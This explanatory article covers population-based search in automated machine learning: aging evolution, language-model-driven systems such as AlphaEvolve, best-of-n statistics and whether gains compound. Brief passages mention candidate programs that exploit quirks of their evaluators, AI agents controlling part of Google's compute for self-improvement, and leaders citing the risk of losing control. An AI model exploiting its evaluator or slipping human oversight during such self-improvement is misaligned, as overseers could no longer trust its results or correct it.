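# Returns to population-based search in automated machine learning as compute scales

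## How population-based search works and how its returns are measured

Population-based search looks for good solutions to problems that nobody can solve by direct calculation. A program keeps a pool of candidate solutions, makes new candidates by changing existing ones, and uses their scores to choose which to build on next. Computer scientists have used such methods for decades, usually calling them evolutionary algorithms. From 2017, researchers applied them on a large scale to the design of neural networks, and in the 2020s they began using language models to make the changes. Both kinds of search can use a great deal of computing power, which raises the question of how much the results improve as that amount grows.

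Neural networks are programs built from simple numerical operations, with adjustable numbers called weights that a computer sets by training on examples. Before training, someone must choose the architecture, meaning which operations the network performs and how they connect. They must also choose the training recipe, which covers everything else that determines how training goes, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are at each stage) and the mixture of data. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses a computer to make such choices. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the field's aim as making progress using "machine compute time instead of human research time".

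Before a search can start, its designers must choose a search space, the set of all candidates the search can produce, and a fitness, the score they give each candidate. A common fitness is validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples withheld from training. Training a full-sized network for every candidate would take too much compute, so designers usually score candidates on a proxy task, a smaller or shorter training run that stands in for the full one. These choices strongly affect the results. Real and colleagues observe that researchers had filled earlier AutoML search spaces so densely with good solutions that advanced methods often did only marginally better than random search, which draws candidates independently from the space and keeps the best.

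### Aging evolution, step by step

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced aging evolution, a simple algorithm that *AutoML-Zero* reused two years later. The candidates are image-classification networks, each built by stacking repeated modules, or cells, of two types. A cell consists of five combinations. Each combination takes two earlier results, applies one of eight standard operations to each (a filter that slides across the image, say, or an average over neighbouring values) and adds the outcomes. The rest of the network's layout stays fixed. There are about 3 × 10^29 ways to fill in the two cells, many of them duplicates, and one experiment trained 20,000 of the possible networks.

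The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Fill the population. The program draws P architectures at random, trains each one on the proxy task and records its accuracy. Real and colleagues set P to 100.
2. Sample S models from the population at random. The same model may come up twice.
3. Take the most accurate of the S as the parent, copy its architecture and make one small random change, a mutation. The change either reroutes a connection, so that a combination draws on a different earlier result, or swaps one operation for another. Once in twenty times the copy stays as it is.
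4. Train the child on the proxy task and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest model, whatever its score.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the program has trained a set number of models. It then returns the most accurate model it trained, even if that model has since left the population. As a proxy task, the search trained small networks for 25 passes through the training data of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures. After the search, the researchers enlarged the best 20 architectures and trained those for 600 passes.

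In many older evolutionary methods, each generation (one round of producing, scoring and selecting candidates) has to finish before the next can begin, so fast machines sit idle waiting for slow ones. Aging evolution has no rounds, so many machines can run the cycle at once without waiting for each other. For comparison, a hundred new models, enough to replace the whole population, can count as one generation.

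S controls selection. With S = 1, the program picks each parent at random, so scores don't affect which architectures have offspring. Scores are used only to pick the best model at the end, as in random search. The method is close to random search but not identical, because each child differs from its parent by at most one change, while random search draws every architecture independently.

A larger S makes the search greedier. In a population of 100, the probability that the parent is one of the ten best models is 10% when S = 1, 19% when S = 2, 93% when S = 25 and 99.5% when S = 50. A larger S also reduces variety. If nearly all children descend from a few parents, the population soon consists of near-copies, and the search misses better designs elsewhere in the space. Real and colleagues tried five settings of P and S, and S = 25 with P = 100 did best, ahead of both S = 2 and S = 50 at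 the same population size.

Step 5 discards models by age, so it eventually removes even the best one. An older rule discarded the worst model in the sample instead. Real and colleagues conjecture that discarding by age helps because training is noisy. Training the same architecture twice gives two different accuracies, so under the older rule one lucky run could keep a model in the population, producing children, for the whole experiment. Under aging, an architecture outlasts its hundred cycles only through descendants, which must also train well. The conjecture has some support from a toy test in which they evolved strings of zeros and ones, scored by the fraction of zeros plus a little noise. Aging pulled ahead of the older rule as the strings got longer.

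### A language model in place of the random change

Swapping one operation for another works when a candidate is a short list of slots, but it usually breaks an ordinary computer program. A language model trained on large amounts of code can instead generate a plausible variant of a program. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) credits this idea to Joel Lehman and colleagues, who published it in 2022. *EvoMaestro* (2026) traces its later development through FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, AlphaEvolve, which scaled the approach up, and ShinkaEvolve, which made it more efficient.

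Most of this method carries over to systems in which language models write the candidate programs. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its AlphaEvolve system as a loop with a database of programs, a component that assembles prompts, language models that write new programs and evaluators that score them. The database is the population. The prompt contains one or more good earlier programs, often with their scores, so choosing those programs is the selection step. The language model's answer is the mutated child, and each child counts as one proposal. The evaluator runs the proposal and returns its fitness, as training on the proxy task did. Systems differ in how they pick parents and what they discard, but *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines the whole class by an evaluator, a population, a language model that edits and a selection procedure.

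When a language model proposes the mutations, each one takes much more compute but is much better aimed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The goal is to fit as many edges as possible on 50 points without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. A classical search adds or removes one edge at a time, while AlphaEvolve uses a language model to edit a program that builds the graph. One call to the model takes vastly more compute than changing an edge, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates, because elegant graphs tend to have short programs, unlike the countless messy near-solutions. This evidence comes from mathematics, so it doesn't establish whether the same trade-off holds for programs that train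 neural networks.

A language model used to mutate programs can also keep returning to the same structures. Gurkan and colleagues had a model mutate a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change without selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited, and most of the variation was in details such as "left" for "right". Classical random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The programs steered an agent around a grid in a toy language, so the percentages may well differ for real code. Without selection, aging evolution becomes something close to random search, whereas a search that uses a language model for mutation may just revisit the same structures.

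When a language model generates the candidates, the counterpart of random search is repeated sampling, which means asking the model for many independent solutions and keeping the best. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) places repeated sampling and evolution on one scale. In the simplest version of the loop, the search divides a budget of C model calls into T generations (its depth) of N children each (its width), so C = T × N. Setting T = 1 puts every call into one generation of parallel attempts, which is repeated sampling. Setting T = C gives a single chain in which every call tries to improve on the best program so far.

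### The best-so-far curve and the units of cost

Researchers usually report a search by plotting the highest score found so far against the compute spent. This best-so-far curve cannot fall, so every search looks like progress. For a single run, the curve rises in steps separated by long flat stretches. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four language-model-driven systems on problems from mathematics and programming contests, with 100 iterations per run, and called the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". The final winner was a median of only six generations from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

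An average over many runs gives a smooth-looking curve that no single run follows, and authors seldom publish the spread. Xing and colleagues complain that most systems of this kind report only the best of an unspecified number of runs. FunSearch is an exception, reporting that 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The height of the curve also doesn't show what produced it. Pelleriti and colleagues list several causes that produce the same score: a new algorithm, better-tuned constants in an old one, an idea the language model had already learned, or a program that exploits a quirk of the evaluator.

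The number of models trained is the simplest unit for the horizontal axis, but it doesn't show how much compute each model takes. In the aging-evolution experiment, training 20,000 models kept 450 GPUs (the processors on which most networks train) busy for about seven days, which is about 3,150 GPU-days, or nearly four GPU-hours per model. In *AutoML-Zero*, the candidates were tiny programs on tiny tasks, and Real and colleagues evaluated 2,000 to 10,000 of them per second on one ordinary processor core, so 20,000 would have taken ten seconds at most.

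GPU-days do not account for the speed of the chip. The same 2018 paper notes that a Tesla P100 can be twice as fast as the K40s in the experiment, so GPU-days from different years cannot meaningfully be added together. GPU-days also do not measure elapsed time. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat the best published bound on one problem much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with 2, but needed more language-model calls in total.

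Counting floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic, measures the compute used in a search in a way that doesn't depend on the chip. The count leaves out idle time and data movement, which also cost money. The abbreviation FLOPs can also cause confusion, because Real and colleagues use it for the operations a finished network performs on one input. That number can be low even for an architecture that took an enormous search to find.

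With language models the obvious unit is the proposal, or the call that produces it. Reported runs span a huge range, from about 150 calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidates for a system called ThetaEvolve. But a call to a large model costs more than a call to a small one, and a long prompt more than a short one. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, capture the length and miss the size of the model. Xing and colleagues put the two together and charge each call

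FLOPs = 2 × P_active × (p_prompt − p_cached + p_out),

where P_active is the number of parameters (weights) in use, and the bracket counts prompt tokens, minus those whose processing the server can reuse from an earlier call, plus the tokens of the answer. A call with 2,000 fresh prompt tokens and an answer of 3,000 comes to 8 × 10^13 operations on a model of 8 billion parameters, and to 1.4 × 10^14 on one of 14 billion.

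This formula omits the compute used by the evaluator. The omission is harmless for a geometry puzzle that takes a second to score. It matters more in Georgiev and colleagues' standard set-up, where each proposal is itself a search program that may try millions of constructions within a fixed time limit of, say, 100 seconds. When scoring a proposal means training a network, the output of one short call can take hours of GPU time to evaluate.

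Dollars can cover all of this, and they are what a laboratory pays, but prices change for commercial reasons unrelated to the search. Counting dollars instead of proposals can reverse the result of a comparison. In one comparison by Georgiev and colleagues, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but its price was roughly a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. A fair comparison measures both searches in the same unit, and that unit has to include whichever cost is largest.

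### The best of n draws

A best-so-far curve rises even when nothing in the search learns. Let F(v) be the chance that a single random draw scores v or less. The best of n independent draws is at most v only if every draw is, which has probability F(v)^n. As n grows, this probability shrinks towards zero for every v that a draw can exceed, so the expected best rises. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed this curve as a reporting standard, with researchers publishing the expected best validation score for every number of random trials up to their budget. One of their reasons, recounted in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), is that a small model can beat a larger one when the tuning budget is small and lose to it when the budget is large.

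For scores that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral. Measured in standard deviations above the mean, the expected best of n draws is

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x, and the integral runs over all x. In general a computer has to evaluate it numerically. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which holds for n from 2 to 100 million. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* adds a cruder upper bound, √(2 ln n), that makes the slowdown easy to see.

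| Draws (n) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Added by the last tenfold increase | Upper bound √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | – | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 4.29 |

Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation and adding the mean converts them to accuracies. If random architectures averaged 90% with a standard deviation of one point, the expected best would be 91.54% after ten draws and 93.85% after ten thousand. The first ten draws would add 1.54 points to the mean, and the next 9,990 would add another 2.31. According to a table from the University of Washington, the eleventh draw adds less than 0.05 standard deviations. Doubling the upper bound requires raising n to the fourth power, as in going from 10 draws to 10,000.

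How quickly the curve flattens depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, which need not be normal. With an exponential tail, which thins out more slowly than a normal one, each tenfold increase in trials adds about 2.3 standard deviations. With a hard ceiling, such as 100% accuracy, the gains must eventually stop. The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to estimate from a small sample. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (2022) estimates the expected gain from one more random trial after k trials, and shows that the error of such an estimate cannot fall below the order of 1/k. When working solutions are very rare, the average is almost meaningless. The 2020 *AutoML-Zero* experiments included trivial tasks for which perhaps one program in 10^12 worked; at 10,000 programs per second, a single core would need about three years of random search to find one.

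Selection can beat this baseline because each new round starts from the best candidate found so far. In an idealised case, the 10,000 draws are split into 100 rounds of 100, and each round's candidates vary around the previous winner as widely as the original draws varied around their mean. Each round would then add 2.51 standard deviations, for a total of 251, compared with 3.85 for independent draws. Real searches gain far less because most changes to a good design make it worse, and fewer changes help as the design improves. The advantage of population-based search therefore depends on how much better changed versions of good candidates perform than fresh draws, and on whether that gain justifies any extra compute per candidate.

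### Improvement, diminishing returns and compounding

Disputes about the value of more search tend to mix up three questions that call for different evidence.

A best-so-far curve shows that a search method finds improvements only if it lies above the curve for random search, or for repeated sampling when a language model writes the candidates, at the same budget measured in the same unit. A rising curve alone is not enough, as the table above shows.

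Returns diminish when each doubling of compute adds less to a search's score than the one before. This can happen even when the search beats the baseline at every budget. Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on how the score is measured. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% adds more percentage points than raising it from 95% to 97.5%, but each step halves the number of errors.

Compounding requires more than inheritance. A gain from one round of search must make the next round's gain larger or achievable with less compute. In aging evolution, each child starts from its parent's architecture, but the possible mutations and the compute needed to train a model of a given size are the same in the last cycle as in the first. The search would compound if it produced something that improved later search, such as a language model that writes better proposals or a training method that reduces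 the compute needed for every later evaluation. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

Returns compound when what one search finds makes later searches more effective. Testing for this requires two further searches with equal budgets, one that uses the earlier search's findings and one that does not. A single best-so-far curve cannot show whether returns compound. A flattening curve does not rule it out, because each run may level off while the next, with better tools, improves faster and ends higher.

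## Two views on whether gains from search can compound

Researchers and companies disagree about how much the gains from search already compound and how much they ever could. On one view, search uses compute to find improvements that reduce the compute needed for training and the next search, and the better models propose better changes. On the other, designers fix a limit on each search's gains in advance, searches find the easiest improvements first, and testing an idea at full scale still takes a lot of compute. A list of successes cannot settle the disagreement, because a laboratory could make gains every year and still need more compute for each one.

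### AlphaEvolve and the case for compounding

For gains to compound, a search must first find an improvement that engineers did not already have. That improvement must reduce the compute needed to train models or run searches, and the saved compute must lead to a model that generates better proposals next time. AlphaEvolve is a well-documented attempt at this cycle because Google has applied it to the systems that train Gemini, the family of language models that generates AlphaEvolve's proposals.

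In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user writes a starting program, which may be crude but has to work, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly changes the marked parts and scores the resulting programs, with many of these cycles running in parallel.

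1. The program database supplies a parent program and several others as inspiration. To preserve variety, its design borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of many kinds, and the other divides the population into "islands" that evolve largely apart.
2. The prompt sampler combines these programs with their scores and with instructions, to which the user can add equations or research papers. A language model can also suggest better instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.
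3. A Gemini model replies with a set of edits, each naming a passage of code and its replacement. In 2025 the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied a large number of proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. The evaluators run the edited program. They can begin with small, easy tests and drop weak programs before the expensive ones.
5. The database stores the new program with its scores.

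The same cycle can work on neural networks. In an illustration from the paper, the program trains an image classifier. The language model proposes increasing the network's blocks of layers from three to six and switching to an optimizer setting that keeps the weights small. This proposal changes both the architecture and the training recipe, whereas a mutation in aging evolution changes a single connection or operation.

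The gain most relevant to compounding came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a specialised chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and this kernel splits each multiplication into tiles small enough for the chip to handle. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the details of the chip, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on Google's own chips. Novikov and colleagues collected realistic grid shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It changes only how the chip divides the work, so the multiplication itself stays the same.

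The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounted for only a small part of training time. If "23% faster" means 23% more work per second, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved only that 5%, so further large gains would have to come from other parts of the system.

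AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if most of its processor capacity is free, and the unused capacity is stranded. For each machine that could take a job, the evolved rule calculates

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the same share for memory. Among other considerations, the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take 20% of both scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The rule therefore prefers machines where the job uses up both resources at a similar rate, which leaves less stranded.

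Novikov and colleagues developed this rule on a simulator fed with past workloads, tested it on more recent ones and deployed it throughout Google's data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind published the original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google can use the recovered compute for anything, including more search.

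Two other results show why a gain from search does not always benefit the company. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel, which handles a central operation in language models, by 32% for one heavily used model. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's custom AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The chip designers confirmed and adopted the change, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the standard design software independently found the same saving later in the process.

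The search also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel work takes several months by hand and days with AlphaEvolve, although the company's announcement says weeks by hand. Either way, engineers could test more ideas in a year, which may matter more for later progress than the 1% saving.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool in TPU design. In two days, it had also found better rules for deciding what to discard from a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months of concerted effort. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, achieved roughly a fourfold speedup in training and running models of the forces between atoms. The gains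 outside Google were much larger, perhaps partly because those systems had received less tuning beforehand.

The developer selected these successes, and the post does not state how much compute the searches used or how many failed. It also gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Such a figure for each generation would be much better evidence of compounding than a longer list of applications.

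The last step in the cycle requires better models to make better proposals. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does benefit from stronger models. When they replaced its usual mixture of Gemini models with a single small one in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the results were significantly worse. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it expected AlphaEvolve to keep improving as language models improved, especially at coding.

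This test compares two sets of existing models on a mathematical task, so it supports only the last step of the cycle. More data, more chips and human research also contributed to the stronger Gemini models' abilities. To show compounding, Google would have to isolate the improvement that came from AlphaEvolve's own savings and show that it made later searches more productive.

### When a search pays for itself

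A compute-intensive search can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help the next search, because it runs once and the savings recur every time the discovered model is used. In their early 2018 preprint on aging evolution, Real and colleagues point out that using a discovered model may take vastly more compute than finding it.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one version of the best network from their main evolution experiments classified 82.8% of the test images correctly, using 23.1 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. A leading hand-designed network reached 82.7% with 42.3 billion. The gain in accuracy is negligible, but anyone running the evolved network on billions of photographs would save nearly half the arithmetic on each one.

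If a search uses C units of compute and its result saves s units per use, the search breaks even after C/s uses. Suppose a search takes 3,150 GPU-days, as one of the aging-evolution experiments did, and reduces the compute needed for training by 1%. It breaks even after 315,000 GPU-days of training. A company training on 10,000 GPUs of the same kind could reach that point in about a month and save 1% of its training compute from then on.

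Growth in a company's use of AI therefore makes more searches worth running, including searches for very small gains. That alone could increase spending on search and produce a steady flow of improvements. Each search would not necessarily be more effective than the last, because the savings described here grow in proportion to use, and the next search may still take more effort to find a smaller gain.

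### What Google's leaders claim

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that this self-improvement is driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He also credited it with the faster pace of model development (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026).

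He had given a more concrete account on the company's podcast earlier that month. As GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) summarises it, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) work in certain parts of the research process, where they test hypotheses, build and train experimental models, and evaluate the results. They also control part of the compute set aside for Gemini, and Google plans to increase that share.

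Kavukcuoglu considers full recursive self-improvement (RSI) still far away, Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, and GoogleWatchBlog reports that no fully automatic process yet produces the next version of Gemini. In the Financial Times interview, Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight because of the risk of losing control of more capable systems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took a similar position in an interview with the technology publication Big Technology. *Far from RSI?* quotes him as saying "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI", although he described self-improvement loops that operate alongside human researchers in parts of model development.

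The size of the effect is unknown outside the company. The Financial Times interview gave no figure, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), and Faisal notes that Google has not disclosed what share of its compute the agents control. Kavukcuoglu can see internal results that outsiders cannot, which gives his account some weight, but he also has a commercial interest in Gemini's reputation. The press accounts also do not establish that the agents use population-based search, since their description would equally fit an agent that planned one experiment at a time, as a human researcher might.

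### The case for diminishing returns

No amount of compute can find a better candidate than the best one in a fixed search space. Real and colleagues saw signs of such a limit when they compared aging evolution with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its scores to generate better architectures. Both methods searched the same space, and their accuracy curves appeared to approach the same limit. Evolution got halfway to that limit in about half the time reinforcement learning took. In a space like this one, a better search algorithm approaches the limit with less compute but doesn't raise it.

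A larger search space is the obvious remedy, though it also contains more bad candidates. Real and colleagues observe that small spaces can give good results sooner because their designers have already excluded bad models, while large spaces need less expert input. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, so its space is too large for any search to exhaust. In a space that large, the practical limit is how much of it a search can explore with the available compute.

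Even below the ceiling, improvements may become harder to find. The same preprint discusses a search method that used less compute and came very close to the best accuracy of its day, and its authors suggest that closing the remaining gap might have taken far more compute. They add, "Diminishing accuracy returns at the high-resource regime would not be surprising." They did not fit a curve to test this expectation. Their ImageNet results show how little room was left by early 2018. The best hand-designed network, the best from reinforcement learning and the best from evolution each had the right answer among its top five predictions for 96.2% of the images.

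Economists have found a similar pattern in research generally. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

They then measured how research productivity changed over time. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. A country would have to double its research effort at the same pace to keep growth steady.

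If AI research follows the same pattern, a search that makes researchers 10% more productive may only offset the growing difficulty of the next discovery. Bloom and colleagues did not study automated search, and their results do not imply that progress must slow. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Supporters of the first view can reply that AI systems will supply research effort much faster than universities can train people. The outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty, which economists study with growth models.

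People also still do work that a search cannot. In Novikov and colleagues' approach, a human defines what AlphaEvolve should achieve, and the system searches for a way to achieve it. Their method needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it excludes tasks that require experiments by hand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

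That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2025 announcement, in which Google DeepMind reported setting up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. This may be partly because a first version of a problem is quick to write, while discovering what is wrong with it takes many runs. Novikov and colleagues also had help from two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who suggested most of the problems behind their new results and advised on how to formulate them. As long as people do this work, making proposals easier to generate will not speed it up, and it will take up a growing share of the time between an idea and a result. AI systems may learn to do it too, and Google's agents already test hypotheses in parts of the research process.

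Better proposals also don't remove the need to test each candidate. AlphaEvolve's largest gains at Google came from problems with reliable tests that take little compute, such as kernels, which a computer can time directly, and scheduling rules, which it can try out in a simulator. Testing a new architecture or training recipe requires a training run. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. At that rate, a search with a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours. But 100 compute-hours is far too little to train a leading language model, so systems that use language models to search for architectures, such as ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve, test their candidates on small models.

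A shortage of chips makes such experiments even more expensive. Pichai told Big Technology that the compute Google has today depends on decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry now wishes they had planned for twice as much. In Kantrowitz's full transcript, *Sundar Pichai*, he says that Google lacks the capacity to meet demand for its Gemini 4 Argon model, and that it gives up short-term cloud revenue to keep compute for developing its leading models. A better search algorithm cannot produce more chips in the same year. But Pichai sees some benefit in scarcity, because it pushes researchers to look for more efficient algorithms.

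### Where the two views part

Both views assume that search finds improvements, but these may come from repeated sampling rather than selection. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier proposals. The full system did better on both mathematical problems they tested. However, they averaged only three runs per setting and plotted the results against the fraction of the compute budget used, without stating its size. If repeated sampling did equally well elsewhere with the same compute, the case for compounding would be weaker, because repeated sampling alone brings ever smaller gains.

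The two views also differ on how fast gains shrink. Both are consistent with a single run levelling off, but someone who expects diminishing returns predicts that later runs will also gain less for the same money, even with better models. Comparing the costs of several successive searches for improvements of the same size would help show which view is right.

Such a trend can be measured only if the gains are real. Google tested the scheduling rule on workloads that the search had not used and then in its working data centres, so the 0.7% is unlikely to be an accident of the scoring. Gains are harder to verify in searches for neural networks because training is noisy. To guard against candidates that scored well by luck, Real and colleagues kept test accuracy hidden from the algorithm and themselves until they plotted the results. The more candidates a search tries, the more chances it has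 to find a lucky score or a flaw in the evaluator, so this problem could grow with the compute budget.

A real gain on a small model may still disappear on a large one. Proponents of the two views have little to dispute about the kernel, because AlphaEvolve tuned it on the actual chips for the grid shapes that its users needed. An architecture that wins among small networks has not been tested at the size where it would be used. If most of these gains survive at scale, laboratories can search with small models and apply the results to their largest ones. If few do, laboratories need to test every promising result on a large model, and the number of large training runs limits how fast they progress.

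The two views differ most over whether one round of search makes the next more effective. On Google's published figures, the direct effect on training time is small. Even if every round found a new 1% saving, halving training time would take 69 rounds. The case for faster compounding therefore rests mainly on better proposals and on the research time that automation saves. No published measurement of either effect separates the contribution of earlier searches from that of more chips, more data and human work.

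## Evolution against random search for neural architectures

Random search draws each candidate independently, so its best result improves slowly as compute grows. A population-based search does better only if selecting candidates by score helps. Researchers have tested whether it does on neural architectures since 2017, at first mostly with image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. The early results disagree, largely because some search spaces contain far more good candidates than others.

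### Three search methods under identical conditions

Search methods are hard to compare across papers because papers also differ in search space, training code and hardware. In 2018, Real and colleagues removed those differences by running aging evolution, reinforcement learning and random search side by side. All three searched the NASNet space of stacked cells and used the same code to build, train and score networks on CIFAR-10. In the reinforcement-learning method, a separate neural network called the controller generates the architectures.

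The researchers tuned evolution and tried eight learning rates for the controller, whose other settings an earlier study had already tuned. They ran each method five times, and each run trained 20,000 models in about 3,150 GPU-days. The fifteen runs would have taken a single GPU about 130 years, so most research groups did not have the resources to repeat them.

By the end of the runs, evolution had lost its early lead over reinforcement learning, but both did better than random search. This ranking held after the researchers enlarged the best architectures and trained them for longer. The evolved networks were then more accurate than those from random search and needed about as much arithmetic per image. They matched the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning networks with less arithmetic. Real and colleagues suspect that evolution favours fast networks indirectly, because a network that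 trains quickly can enter the population and have offspring sooner.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) plots evolution's margin over random search but doesn't state it as a number. An earlier experiment in the same search space, from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), gives some idea of its size. It compared reinforcement learning with random search after equal numbers of models, scoring each network after 20 passes through the training data. The best network from reinforcement learning beat the best from random search by more than 1% on CIFAR-10, and the averages of the top 5 and top 25 were better too. Since evolution matched reinforcement learning in the 2018 comparison, its margin over random search was probably similar for small, briefly trained networks. The margin after full training could well be smaller.

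Selection also favored designs in which more partial results fed directly into each cell's output. The final evolved populations had, on average, three standard deviations more of these connections than randomly generated networks. Real and colleagues then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that accuracy rose with the number. They also acknowledge that random search might find equally good networks if it ran for a very long time.

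The best-known network from the experiment is AmoebaNet-A, which had the highest validation accuracy of the evolved networks. With 87 million parameters, it reached 82.8% on ImageNet. NASNet-A, found by reinforcement learning, reached 82.7% at nearly the same size, and a network from a third search method reached 82.9%. The researchers enlarged AmoebaNet-A to 469 million parameters and set a record of 83.9%. That version used about 4.5 times as much arithmetic per image, and they did not enlarge the other networks to match, so the record is weak evidence for evolution as a search method. The ImageNet comparison also included no network from random search.

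### Random search with cheaper tests

The random search of 2018 was fair in that it followed the same rules as its competitors, but it was slow because it trained every candidate for the full 25 passes, including those that looked hopeless after one or two. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, credit Real and colleagues with a thorough comparison, but object that methods that only partially train candidates were already orders of magnitude faster than this kind of random search. Other papers had used much weaker baselines. On one standard task, the search method ENAS was compared with a single random architecture, and another method, DARTS, with eight.

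Li and Talwalkar built two stronger versions of random search. The first adds early stopping. It draws architectures at random, trains each for one pass through the data, then trains the best quarter for four times as long. It repeats this selection up to a limit of 300 passes per architecture, so most of the compute goes to the few candidates that keep doing well.

Their second version adds weight sharing, which avoids training each candidate separately. The program builds one large network that contains every architecture in the search space. For each small batch of training examples, it picks an architecture at random and updates only the weights that this architecture uses. After training, it scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and picks the best. It does this four times, retrains the four winners from scratch and keeps the best. On CIFAR-10, weight sharing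 reduced search time to about 0.8 GPU-minutes per architecture, compared with 19 GPU-minutes for early stopping and four GPU-hours for full training.

Both versions searched the same space as DARTS, which blends all the possible operations at each position and adjusts the blend by gradient descent, the method also used to train the weights. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and next-word prediction on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Penn Treebank results are measured in perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

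| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, as run by DARTS's developers | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29 ± 0.15 | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03 ± 0.13 | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85 ± 0.08 | 9.7 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78 ± 0.12 | 10 |

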